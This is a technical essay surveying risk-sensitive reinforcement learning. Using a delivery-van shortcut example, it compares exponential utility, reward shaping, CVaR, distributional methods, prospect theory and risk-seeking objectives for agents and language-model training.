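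Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all possible runs in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Applying an increasing utility curve to the return doesn't change the order of runs. So if a new reward's return equalled the utility of the old return, the curve would have to be a straight line. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markovian reward can express exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility.

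The proof represents each run as a point in space. Each coordinate is the number of times a particular state-action pair occurs in the run, with later occurrences given less weight. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its pair, so runs with equal returns lie on a flat slice of the space. Runs that contain only two pairs lie on a straight edge between two corners, which represent runs that repeat just one of the pairs. With a discount factor of 0.5 or more, these runs fill the edge without gaps, much as strings of binary digits fill the interval from 0 to 1. Two rewards that rank runs the same way must also agree on ties. The points where a slice for one reward cuts the edges must therefore have equal returns under the other reward too, and those points are enough to determine the whole slice. The slices of the two rewards are then parallel, which makes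 one return a straight-line function of the other.

A Markovian reward can still make any one chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and *stationary*, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for the chosen action and −1 for any other. The designer then has to know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent little to work out. A penalty for entering the shortcut is a mild version of this approach, since it prevents one known gamble but doesn't address others.

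The theorem also covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including many that cannot happen in a given environment. If the environment is a tree, with only one path to each state, everything the agent has collected can be worked out from the state, so a reward can reproduce any curve. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would stop working in a different one.

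Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward could account for all of intelligence. They list risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities among what a single-number reward can represent. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that such rewards are general enough and want agents to receive several rewards at once. For risk aversion, I think the obstacle is mostly what the agent can observe. A single reward per step is enough if the state records how much reward the agent has already earned.

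### Keeping a running total

Let y be the total so far, and make it part of the state. When a reward r arrives, pay the agent

u(y + r) − u(y)

instead of r. Over a whole run each payment cancels part of the one before, and what remains is the utility of the final total minus the utility of the starting total. An agent that maximises the average sum of these payments therefore maximises average utility. In the two-step example, 100 followed by 100 now pays 10 and then 4.14. The coin flip averages 7.07, as it should.

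Bäuerle and Rieder analyse an equivalent arrangement that gives no reward until the end, then gives the utility of the total reward. They prove that the agent only needs to remember the current state and the running total. The idea goes back at least to David Kreps's work in 1977. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the running total the agent's *stock* and give it to a deep reinforcement learning agent as an input. In the Atari game *Pong*, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores when the experimenters changed its starting stock.

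A larger problem is that tracking the total makes learning harder. A Q-table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and total, and a neural network has to learn sensible values for totals that rarely occur in training. The problems with large penalties also return, since the disaster has a reward of about −1.8 million at k = 0.0098.

The payments cancel only if the agent adds them up without discounting. For the utility of a discounted return, Bäuerle and Rieder also add the current step's discount, z, to the state. The payment becomes u(y + zr) − u(y), and the agent still adds up the payments without further discounting. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead divide the stock by the discount factor at every step. This avoids the extra variable, but it works only for objectives whose ranking of gambles stays the same when outcomes are rescaled, which excludes exponential utility.

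### The multiplicative recursion

An agent with exponential utility and no discounting does not need to track how much reward it has already earned. Past reward multiplies the average of e^(−kX) by the same factor for every option, so it cannot change the choice. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) assumes this kind of constant attitude to risk, and most later work on risk in sequential decisions builds on it.

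Let D_n(s) be the lowest average of e^(−k × remaining return) that the agent can achieve from state s with n steps to go. Lower is better, and D_0 is 1. Then

D_n(s) = min E[e^(−kr) D_(n−1)(s′)]

where the minimum runs over actions and s′ is the next state. Ordinary planning adds each reward to the value of what follows, and this recursion multiplies instead. At k = 0.002, with one trip left, the safe route gives 0.9841 and the shortcut gives 0.9866, so the agent takes the safe route. With two trips left, it multiplies both figures by 0.9841 and makes the same choice. Taking −(1/k) ln D at any point recovers the certainty equivalent, which is 8 for one safe trip and 16 for two.

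Discounting breaks this arrangement. A reward that arrives t steps from the start is multiplied by γ^t, which has the same effect as shrinking k to kγ^t. Suppose the agent makes one trip per step, with k = 0.002 and a discount factor of 0.99. It declines the shortcut at first, but after 49 steps its effective coefficient has fallen below 0.00123, and it takes the shortcut on every trip from then on. A designer who tests only the start of each run would miss the change.

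*A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Stratton Jaquette, 1976) shows that the best policies under discounted exponential utility need not be stationary. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a planning method that handles this by using a different exponential at each step, though the resulting policy changes over time. Learning methods have lagged behind planning, and *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports finding no earlier table-based algorithm that learns the best stationary policy for this objective. When runs have a natural end, it is easier to drop the discount.

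### Why potential-based shaping leaves risk alone

Ng, Harada and Russell proved their guarantee about the best policy for potential-based shaping. In their 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they let the designer assign any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state. The agent then receives an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Add these terms over a run of T steps, discounting each by the usual factor. The potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. What is left is

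γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so every possible return from that state shifts by the same amount. The distribution of returns keeps its shape, and rare disasters stay as far below ordinary outcomes as before.

Suppose a designer tries to deter the agent from taking the shortcut by giving that stretch of road a potential of −500, with zero everywhere else and no discounting. Entering the shortcut subtracts 500 from the reward, and leaving it adds 500 back, whether the trip ends in a delivery or a crash, so the shortcut still returns 10 or −1000. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are adjusted by the potentials. The designer's change therefore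 amounts to a pessimistic initial estimate of the shortcut's value. The agent may avoid the shortcut for a while, or permanently if it explores too little, but only because that estimate is inaccurate.

A constant shift makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent or to one with exponential utility. For an agent with another utility curve, it acts like a change in starting wealth, which can alter some choices but does not reliably make the agent more cautious. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from rescaling, any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy in some environment.

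The payment u(y + r) − u(y) also looks like a difference of potentials, where the potential is the utility of the running total. It works because it replaces the original reward rather than being added to it, and because the potential at the end of the run is the utility of the final total rather than zero.

### Cost function hacking

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone object to making robots cautious by reshaping rewards or costs. They warn that this can quickly become "cost function hacking", in which careless adjustments make a robot behave irrationally. They would leave the costs unchanged and choose a better way to summarise the cost distribution.

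To say what "better" means, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover whatever the robot might do. The costs must be in money, and the deposit is the robot's risk. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a sensible agency would follow six rules:

- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
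- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 adds 100 to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.
- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum.
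- Law invariance: only the probabilities of the various costs matter, not which event causes which cost.

The average cost, the worst possible cost and CVaR satisfy all six. Some popular alternatives fail badly. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with one whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The second never has a lower cost, so nobody should prefer it. But a robot that minimises the average plus the variance scores the two at 3.75 and 3.4375, and picks the second. Value at risk, which is the cost at a chosen percentile, does worse. In another of their examples, a robot using it prefers a controller with a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion to one whose cost never exceeds 3, because the disaster lies just beyond the chosen percentile.

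Exponential utility avoids the error with the two controllers because its certainty equivalent is monotone. It also satisfies translation invariance and law invariance, but it breaks the other three rules. If we double every amount in the running example and keep k at 0.001, the shortcut's certainty equivalent becomes 13.48 while the safe route yields 16, so an agent that used to take the shortcut now refuses it.

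The extra caution may be just what the designer wants if the stakes really have doubled, and halving k easily removes it if only the units have changed. Similarly, if two vans would crash together on the same icy road, exponential utility sets the deposit for both at more than twice the deposit for one, which is what a firm that could survive one crash but not two would want. Positive homogeneity and comonotone additivity seem to me natural rules for an insurer with large reserves, but much less natural for catastrophes.

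Expected utility satisfies translation invariance only if the utility curve is exponential or straight, and positive homogeneity rules out the exponential. An agent with a straight curve ranks gambles by their average reward, so it has no risk aversion. A designer who wants a cautious agent that follows all six rules therefore has to give up the independence condition behind expected utility.

Giving up expected utility can make decisions inconsistent when they come in sequence. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that CVaR rejects at the outset but would accept one step later, whatever happened in that step. Expected utility of the total return cannot produce this reversal, because a plan that meets a fixed standard in every possible next state also meets it on average. They restore consistency by applying the risk measure one step at a time, working back from the end, but concede that the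 resulting number is hard to interpret. This weakens the analogy with a deposit that had motivated the rules.

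## Training on the worst outcomes

A designer can also leave the rewards unchanged and change how the agent learns from them. An ordinary agent weights each result by how often it happens. The alternatives give extra weight to bad results, and they differ mainly in how they define "bad".

### Learning more from bad surprises

Q-learning moves each estimate by a fraction α of the surprise,

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

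which is positive when things go better than the agent estimated and negative when they go worse. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a variant that Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed in 2002. It multiplies good surprises by 1 − k and bad ones by 1 + k, for some k between −1 and 1. A positive k makes the agent risk-averse and a negative k makes it risk-seeking.

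The estimate settles at the value m where the weighted surprises cancel out. For the shortcut, that means

0.999 (1 − k)(10 − m) = 0.001 (1 + k)(m + 1000)

With k = 0.3, the shortcut is worth about 8.13, so the agent still takes it. With k = 0.5, the shortcut is worth about 6.98, so the agent prefers the safe option, which is worth 8. The agent's preference switches at about k = 0.33.

Curving the surprise avoids the problem with curving each reward. Once the agent has learned that it will receive 0 and then 100, the surprise at each step is zero, so the sequence is worth 100 whatever k is. A coin flip between two zeros and two hundreds is worth only 100(1 − k), so the agent prefers the sure option. Curving each reward could not produce this preference, and curving the surprise produces it without a running total.

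The drawback is that the rule treats large and small disappointments alike. A coin flip between 17 and nothing is worth 8.5(1 − k), or 5.95 at k = 0.3, so the agent turns down this harmless gamble well before it turns down the shortcut. To make the agent refuse any shortcut that fails more than once in a million trips, k has to be about 0.999. The coin flip is then worth less than 0.01, compared with 8.15 under exponential utility set to the same tolerance.

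As k approaches 1, the agent learns less and less from results that are better than expected, and its estimate sinks towards the worst result it has had. María Malfaz and Miguel Salichs built an early variant of Q-learning on a similar idea, modelled on fear. Their agent records each action's worst result alongside the usual estimate, and a "daring factor" controls how much the worst result counts. In a simple weighted mix of the two, a weight of 0.1% on the worst result lowers the shortcut's value to 7.98, which is enough to make the agent refuse it. But the record doesn't include how often the worst result occurs, so an action that caused a disaster once in a billion trials looks as bad as one that causes it every week.

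Shen and colleagues generalise the approach by applying any increasing curve to the surprise. They prove that the estimates converge if the slope of the curve stays between two positive limits. An exponential curve breaks this condition, so they cut it off at large values. Convergence also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, as in ordinary Q-learning. An agent that keeps trying dangerous actions will keep having disasters, so the guarantee is useful in practice only in a simulator. Raising k, like raising the penalty, cannot deter an agent that has never had a disaster.

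### Averaging the worst cases

To work out the shortcut's conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, take 100,000 trips, of which 100 end in disaster. The worst 1% are 1,000 trips, made up of the 100 disasters and 900 ordinary trips, and their average is

(100 × (−1000) + 900 × 10) / 1000 = −91

The worst half contains the same 100 disasters and 49,900 ordinary trips, and averages 7.98. An agent that maximises either figure takes the safe route, which is worth 8 at any level.

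Textbook definitions can go wrong here. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, first define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the chosen percentile. That works when outcomes vary smoothly. But the 1% point of the shortcut is 10, so every trip is at or below it, and the definition gives the plain average of 8.99. A second formula in the same paper, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev, handles both cases:

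CVaR = max over η of { η − E[max(0, η − X)] / α }

Here α is the fraction of outcomes counted as the worst, X is the outcome and η is a target. Each unit by which the outcome falls short of the target lowers the value by 1/α. For the shortcut at α = 0.01, the best target is 10 and the average shortfall is 1.01, so the value is 10 − 1.01/0.01 = −91.

The same formula can be used to choose α. A shortcut that fails with probability p has a CVaR of 10 − 1010p/α, provided p is no larger than α. The agent takes it only if p is below α/505. An agent that considers only the worst 1% of trips therefore takes the shortcut only if it fails less than once in 50,500 trips. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires an α of about 0.05%. It is easy to mistake "the worst 1%" for a 1% failure rate, though in this example the mistake makes the agent more cautious than intended.

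Value at risk is the outcome at a chosen percentile. At 1%, it is +10 for the shortcut however terrible the disaster is, so it does not reflect the disaster. To compare these criteria with the plain average and with the mean minus a multiple of the variance, suppose the agent must choose between a sure 8 and one of three gambles: the shortcut, the coin flip for 17 or nothing, and a free ticket that gives 8 plus a one-in-a-thousand chance of another 1,000.

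| Criterion | Shortcut | Coin flip | Free ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.99 | 8.50 | 9.00 |
| Asymmetric learning, k = 0.3 | 8.13 | 5.95 | 8.54 |
| Asymmetric learning, k = 0.5 | 6.98 | 4.25 | 8.33 |
| Mean minus 0.002 × variance | 6.95 | 8.36 | 7.00 |
| Value at risk, 1% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst half | 7.98 | 0 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −91 | 0 | 8 |

Value at risk makes the wrong choice on both dangerous-looking gambles, accepting the shortcut and refusing the coin flip. Mean minus variance handles both sensibly but refuses the free ticket, which can never do worse than the safe route, because unusually good outcomes also raise the variance. CVaR never ranks such a gamble below the safe route, but it ranks the ticket no higher either, and it values the coin flip at zero. A penalty or an exponential curve is better for a designer who wants the agent to accept ordinary gambles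 and refuse only disasters.

The most direct way to train for CVaR is to run the agent many times, keep the worst runs, and adjust the policy to do better on those. Muni and colleagues say such methods need a lot of data and suffer from what earlier researchers called "blindness to success". At the 1% level, the agent learns from the worst 10 of every 1,000 runs and ignores the rest, including any in which it found a better way to do the task.

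Still, a strict level can make it easier to decide whether to take the shortcut. The agent has a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster in 3,000 trips. If it sees just one, its estimate for the shortcut's worst 1% of outcomes is −24, far below the safe route's 8. At the worst-half level, the true values are 7.98 for the shortcut and 8 for the safe route, and the agent needs millions of trips to tell them apart.

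### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning avoids discarding runs by estimating the whole distribution of returns for each state and action, rather than a single number. After a reward r, the agent takes the stored distribution for its chosen action in the next state, multiplies every return by γ, adds r, and blends the result into the distribution for the state and action that led to the reward. It can then compute the average, CVaR or any other summary from the distribution.

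A network can store a distribution of returns only approximately. *Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021) describes the main ways to do so. The first deep version, C51, estimates a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced returns, so the designer has to know the range of returns in advance. A later version estimates the return at each of a fixed set of evenly spaced percentiles, and others estimate it at percentiles drawn at random.

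Both evenly spaced versions can fail on the running example. With 51 possible returns between −1000 and 10, neighbouring values are 20.2 apart. C51 splits the probability of the safe route's return of 8 between the two nearest values, 10 and −10.2. This keeps the average right but gives the safe route an imaginary 10% chance of −10.2.

The percentile version can produce the opposite error. With 200 percentiles, placed at 0.25%, 0.75% and so on, the return at every one of them is 10, because the disaster occupies only the lowest 0.1%. The estimate therefore misses the disaster, and even the average comes out at 10. It takes more than 500 evenly spaced percentiles to include a disaster with a probability of one in a thousand, and more than 500,000 for one in a million. Random percentiles are easier to concentrate on the worst outcomes. If the agent draws them only from the worst 1%, one draw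 in ten lands on the one-in-a-thousand disaster. Extreme value methods extrapolate beyond the outcomes the agent has seen.

Many distributional agents still choose the action with the highest average return and use the distribution only to learn better. One way to try to make such an agent cautious is to have it choose the action with the best CVaR in each state. According to a 2022 result by Lim and Malik, which Muni and colleagues cite, the resulting policy is optimal neither for the CVaR of the whole run nor for CVaR applied step by step.

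### Whole runs and single steps

To see how the two objectives differ, suppose that one day in a hundred begins with a robbery that costs the van's owner 5,000. The agent makes one trip each day, after any robbery, and aims to maximise the average outcome over the worst 2% of days.

Robbery days make up half of that 2% whatever the agent does next. The other half comes from ordinary days, so on those days the agent should take the safe route to keep disasters out of the worst 2%. On a robbery day, every possible ending already falls within the worst 2%, so only the average ending matters and the agent should take the shortcut.

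After a robbery, an agent that recalculates CVaR for the rest of the day gets −40.5 for the shortcut and 8 for the safe route, so it departs from its original plan and chooses the safe route. To follow that plan, it has to remember the target it set at the start and how far it is from that target.

The departure may well be an improvement. If the disaster to avoid is a death, a robbery in the morning is no reason to accept a higher chance of death in the afternoon. Muni and colleagues prove that an agent far enough below its target maximises its average return, and that an agent far enough above it is indifferent between all actions, because no loss could bring it below the target. Maximising whole-run CVaR can therefore make an agent careless after very bad luck or very good luck.

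The step-by-step version that Majumdar and Pavone prefer values each action by the CVaR of the next reward plus the value of the next state. The agent keeps to its plan, but its caution accumulates with each step. Suppose an agent faces a hundred coin flips that each pay 17 or nothing. The average total is 850, and the average over the worst 1% of runs is about 620. Step-by-step CVaR at 1% values the series at zero, because each flip has a 50% chance of paying nothing. Asymmetric learning also works step by step, and with k = 0.3 it values the series at 595, which is less than the average over the worst 1% of runs.

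### Turning CVaR into a reward at every step

In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott gave an exact solution for whole-run CVaR that adds a running total, z, to the state. The total z starts at minus the target and tracks the rewards collected. The agent receives nothing until the end, when it is penalized for any shortfall. Muni and colleagues identify two practical problems. The agent gets no feedback during the run, and if the run never ends, it gets none at all. Also, if the agent starts with a table of zeros, the usual update leaves them unchanged, so it learns nothing.

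Their remedy is to charge for the shortfall as it arises. At each step the agent receives the change in its shortfall,

min(0, z + r) − min(0, z)

and then updates z to (z + r)/γ. The division by γ compensates for discounting. This is the payment u(y + r) − u(y) again, with a curve that is straight below the target and flat above it.

With a target of 8 and no discounting, z starts at −8. The safe route gives a reward of 8. A successful shortcut also counts as 8, since the agent gets nothing for exceeding the target, while a disaster still counts as the full −1,000. The shortcut averages 6.992, so the agent takes the safe route. The right target is not known in advance, so the algorithm learns values for every z on a grid, then picks the starting z with the best CVaR. The learned values cover all risk levels, so a designer can switch from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% without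 retraining.

Extra state variables usually slow learning, but here the reward determines the next value of z exactly. The algorithm can therefore use a single real step to compute what would have happened at every other z and update them all. The larger table requires more memory and computation but no extra experience.

Muni and colleagues prove that planning with the new payments converges to the correct values from any bounded starting point. Q-learning also converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The grid introduces an error of at most

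γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

in the CVaR, where Δ is the spacing of the grid. This bound becomes weak for rare events. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9 and 5,000 grid values, it is about 0.4 when α is 1 and about 40 when α is 0.01, in a task where returns lie between −100 and 0. The actual error can be much smaller, and in the paper's tests the upper and lower estimates closed in on each other as the grid became finer.

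The experiment used a four-by-five grid on which a robot had to reach a goal without entering craters. Each ordinary step carried a penalty of 1, a step in a crater carried a penalty of 10, and a quarter of the time the robot did not move as intended. The researchers trained the robot with Q-learning for 75,000 runs and tested each resulting policy on 10,000 more. As α fell, the robot entered craters less often, and it switched to a longer, safer route at an α somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6. At small α, its worst runs were better than those of a risk-neutral robot, but it had to travel farther.

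The penalty for a crater was only ten times the penalty for a step, and the robot encountered many craters in training, so the experiment confirms that the method works as the theory predicts but provides little evidence about rare disasters. It also used tables rather than neural networks, which Muni and colleagues leave to future work. Even here, discounting caused some trouble because a crater late in the run counted for less than one near the start.

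### Searching ahead with distributions

An agent with a simulator can also weigh risks just before it acts. *Monte Carlo tree search*, the planning method used by the Go program AlphaGo, simulates many possible continuations from the current state and usually stores the average return of each action. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that store a distribution of returns for each action instead. CATSO keeps a histogram, while PATSO keeps a list of weighted returns and merges the closest pair when the list is full.

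Both algorithms choose which action to simulate next by drawing a random distribution that is plausible given the results so far, calculating its CVaR, and adding a bonus for actions they have tried less. They pass CVaR values back up the tree, so they optimise the step-by-step version. In theory, the error in the estimated value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, apart from errors due to the histogram or the merging. The proof for CATSO assumes a fixed histogram, but the experiments used one that stretched to fit new results.

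Trinh and colleagues compared the algorithms with UCT, a standard tree search that uses averages, and with two UCT variants. Each planner ran between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations on five small problems with 50 random seeds. The table gives the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs.

| Problem | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 119.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Road network | 2.78 | 3.36 | 0.00 |
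| Path beside a cliff | 8.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Betting | 21.12 | 2.02 | 8.46 |
| Guarded maze | 61.70 | 1.32 | 0.00 |

PATSO had fewer catastrophes than UCT on all five problems, and CATSO had fewer than UCT on four. On the fifth, the road network, CATSO did no better than UCT, even though its estimate of the CVaR was off by only 1.43, compared with 7.57 for UCT and 5.06 for PATSO. One possible reason is that the planners optimised step-by-step CVaR, while Trinh and colleagues counted catastrophes over complete runs.

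The treasure problem shows how much average reward this caution can sacrifice. The safe option gives a reward of 2. The risky one gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, for an average of 194. UCT took the gamble and lost 10 in about 60% of runs, and the paper counts each such loss as a catastrophe. CATSO and PATSO, which looked at the worst quarter of outcomes, chose the safe option, though few owners would want them to. The hazards were also common enough for these planners to find easily in simulation. Even the wind beside the cliff struck 2% of the time.

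### Copying human attitudes to risk

Some researchers model an agent's attitude to risk on that of people. *Cumulative prospect theory* (CPT), which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people typically choose between gambles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, they feel losses more strongly than gains, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. They also give rare extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants.

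Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, list Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. A gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88. For the probabilities, Tversky and Kahneman use the formula

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

with η = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A one-in-a-thousand loss then gets a weight of 0.0084, more than eight times its probability. With zero as the reference point, the shortcut's certainty equivalent is −0.33, so an agent with these preferences firmly refuses it.

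The same weighting makes the agent overvalue small chances of large rewards. A one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 1,000, and otherwise nothing, is worth 1 on average, but the agent values it at 8.11, slightly more than a sure 8.

Copying only part of the human pattern can produce a reckless agent. Shen and colleagues fitted their surprise-based learner to 30 volunteers who played stockbrokers for 80 rounds of three investments each. It explained their choices much better than ordinary Q-learning or a learner that applies a curve to the rewards themselves. Most of the fitted curves flattened out for large surprises in both directions, which means the volunteers were cautious about good surprises and risk-seeking about bad ones. One of the paper's example curves has this shape, taking the square root of good surprises and 1.5 times the square root of bad ones. An agent that learns with it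 values the shortcut at 9.998, more than a risk-neutral agent does. The flattening greatly reduces the effect of a huge loss, and the curve gives no extra weight to rare events. This makes it a poor rule for avoiding catastrophes, even if it describes well how people learn about stocks.

Markowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to maximise the full CPT value. This value depends on how each run ranks among the others, so the agent cannot calculate it one step at a time. They estimated it by sorting a batch of runs by return and weighting each run by its rank. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, the worst of 100 runs, if it counts as a loss, gets about 4% of the weight instead of 1%.

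Training has two stages. In the first, a standard algorithm trains the whole network to maximise average return. In the second, the researchers freeze all the layers except the last, reset that layer to random values, and retrain it to maximise CPT value. They nudge all its weights at once in a random direction, run a batch, nudge them the opposite way, and run another. They use the difference in CPT value between the two batches to estimate which way to move the weights. Each estimate is noisy, so they average several before every update. They freeze most of the network because this noise makes the method work poorly with large numbers of weights.

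They tested the result on a simulated robot crossing a crowd of pedestrians who could not see it. The robot earned 0.1 for each unit of progress towards a goal 10 units away and lost 0.02 per step. A collision ended the run. Compared with training for average reward, training for CPT value led to fewer bad outcomes and made the best outcomes only slightly worse, because the robot gave up some speed for more reliable progress.

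The only penalty for a collision in this test was losing the progress the robot could still have made, so hitting a pedestrian just before the goal carried almost no penalty. Changing the robot's attitude to risk cannot correct a reward that leaves out the harm to the pedestrian. The method also needs disasters in its batches, and a batch of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of not including a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs.

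### Learning rewards from people who dislike risk

Instead of writing the reward by hand, designers often ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and fit a reward to their answers. The usual fitting method assumes that people judge a gamble by its average value. If they don't, the fitted reward may misstate how much they value the outcomes, because their attitude to risk also affected their answers.

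Suppose a person with Tversky and Kahneman's preferences regards the disaster in the shortcut example as a loss of 1,000, and therefore values the shortcut at −0.33. A fitting method that assumes people value gambles by their average outcome can match this value only by setting the disaster at about −10,300, roughly ten times the actual loss. An agent trained with that penalty would agree with the person about this shortcut but be far too cautious about other gambles. When the probability of failure is one in five, for example, the person weights failure at only about 1.3 times its probability.

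Tung and colleagues tested for this problem in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each of the robot's seven possible actions 50 times to get a distribution of outcomes, which they scored on clearance, disturbance to pedestrians, progress, smoothness and collisions. Artificial users, some risk-neutral and some following CPT, then compared pairs of actions. One learner assumed that users judged actions by their average outcomes, while the other fitted a reward and a CPT attitude to risk together.

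With CPT users, the CPT learner's choices improved steadily as it saw more comparisons, while those of the simpler learner, designed for risk-neutral users, remained worse. With risk-neutral users, the simpler learner did better, probably because the CPT learner needed data to fit unnecessary parameters. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner did worse with CPT users because it distorted the reward, although they measured only the quality of the choices, not the distortion.

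The results are preliminary. All the users were artificial, and the CPT learner had the advantage of assuming exactly the kind of preferences they had. The score also measured agreement with each user's own valuation, so a learner could do well by copying a CPT user's taste for long shots as well as their fear of collisions. Fitting the reward and the attitude to risk separately would let a designer keep the reward but replace the attitude to risk with, for instance, a stricter limit on collisions. Tung and colleagues did not test an agent built that way.

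## Risk-seeking agents, wanted and unwanted

Risk-seeking behavior is dangerous in a robot that moves among pedestrians, but it can help an agent that is still learning in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. Designers therefore sometimes make agents risk-seeking on purpose. Agents can also become risk-seeking by accident, often because something in the set-up limits how much they can lose.

### What a convex curve does to a penalty

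Reversing the sign of k in exponential utility makes the curve convex. If β is the strength of the risk seeking, the certainty equivalent of an uncertain return X is

CE = (1/β) ln E[e^(βX)]

As β grows from zero, this value moves from the average outcome towards the best possible one. At β = 0.01, the shortcut is worth 9.90. The free ticket, which gives a guaranteed 8 plus a tiny chance of another 1,000, is worth about 322, although its average is 9.

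Increasing the penalty for a disaster has almost no effect on such an agent. Because e^(βX) is never negative, a disaster adds at worst nothing to the average, and the shortcut is still worth 9.90 when a disaster scores −2 million. The agent prefers the safe 8 only if the shortcut fails more than about 2% of the time, however large the penalty. Averaging over only the best outcomes has a similar effect, because the best half of shortcut trips includes no disasters and averages exactly 10. An agent trained this way needs some other protection before it acts where it can do harm.

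### Escaping a mediocre solution

Risk seeking can help when an agent has settled on a fairly good action and rarely tries a better one. Suppose it chooses an action with reward 0.6 on 90% of tries, one with reward 0 on 9%, and the best one, with reward 1, on 1%. The average reward is 0.55, so the 0.6 action is slightly better than average, and it gets most of the reinforcement because the agent tries it so often. One ordinary learning step of size 1 makes the best action about 3% less likely. With the risk-seeking objective at β = 4, a step of the same size makes it about 0.3% more likely.

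*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large enough β always raises the probability of the best action in a simple choice of this kind. It also proves that beyond some point a larger β slows the improvement. In a test with 100 actions, agents started on a peak worth 0.6, some distance from another worth 1. Those with β below 4 stayed on the lower peak, while those with β of 4 or more reached the higher one.

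They then applied the method to language models learning mathematics. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker marks them, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is ordinarily its reward minus the group's average. The risk-seeking version replaces this with

advantage = (1/β) (e^(βr) / average of e^(βr) − 1)

where r is the answer's reward. At β = 2, one right answer among 16 gets an advantage of 2.14 instead of 0.94, so the model learns more from a rare success. One wrong answer among 16 gets −0.43 instead of −0.94, so it learns less from a rare failure.

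The results fit this pattern. With the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of the training sets, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 48.3% when a problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 answers was right, and from 26.6% to 28.6% with a single answer. Compared with the ordinary method, 8% of all problems went from never solved to solvable, while 3% went the other way. But another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, while 1% became always solved. This is a good trade in mathematics, but it would be a bad one where an occasional failure would be a catastrophe.

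### Scoring the best of several tries

An agent that will get several attempts has a good reason to try something uncertain. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, build an objective on this idea. They call it ReMax, and it scores a policy by the expected best of M tries:

E[max(μ(a₁), …, μ(a_M))]

Here each action a is drawn independently from the policy, and μ(a) is the action's true value. The agent does not know these values, so the average is also over the values it believes are possible.

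In one example, one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the agent is 75% sure that the right-hand lever gives the reward. With one try, it should always pull that lever, for an expected score of 0.75. With two tries, the best policy pulls it only 75% of the time and has an expected score of 0.8125. With three, the best policy pulls it about 63% of the time, and the expected score rises to 0.90. The agent explores without an exploration bonus because its score is the best result across its tries, which repeating the same action cannot improve.

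The size of the possible prize also matters. Suppose one lever is certainly worth 2, while the other is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The second lever averages only 1, but an agent with two tries should pull it about 31% of the time. If the second lever could be worth at most 2, the agent should never pull it.

ReMax differs from a convex curve in that it rewards trying actions whose value is *unknown* (epistemic uncertainty). Once the agent knows the true values, it should choose the best action every time, however many tries it has. In the version for longer tasks, an action's true value is its return averaged over the environment's randomness, so an agent that knew the shortcut's odds would still value it at 8.99. While the agent is learning those odds, though, it has an extra reason to try the shortcut.

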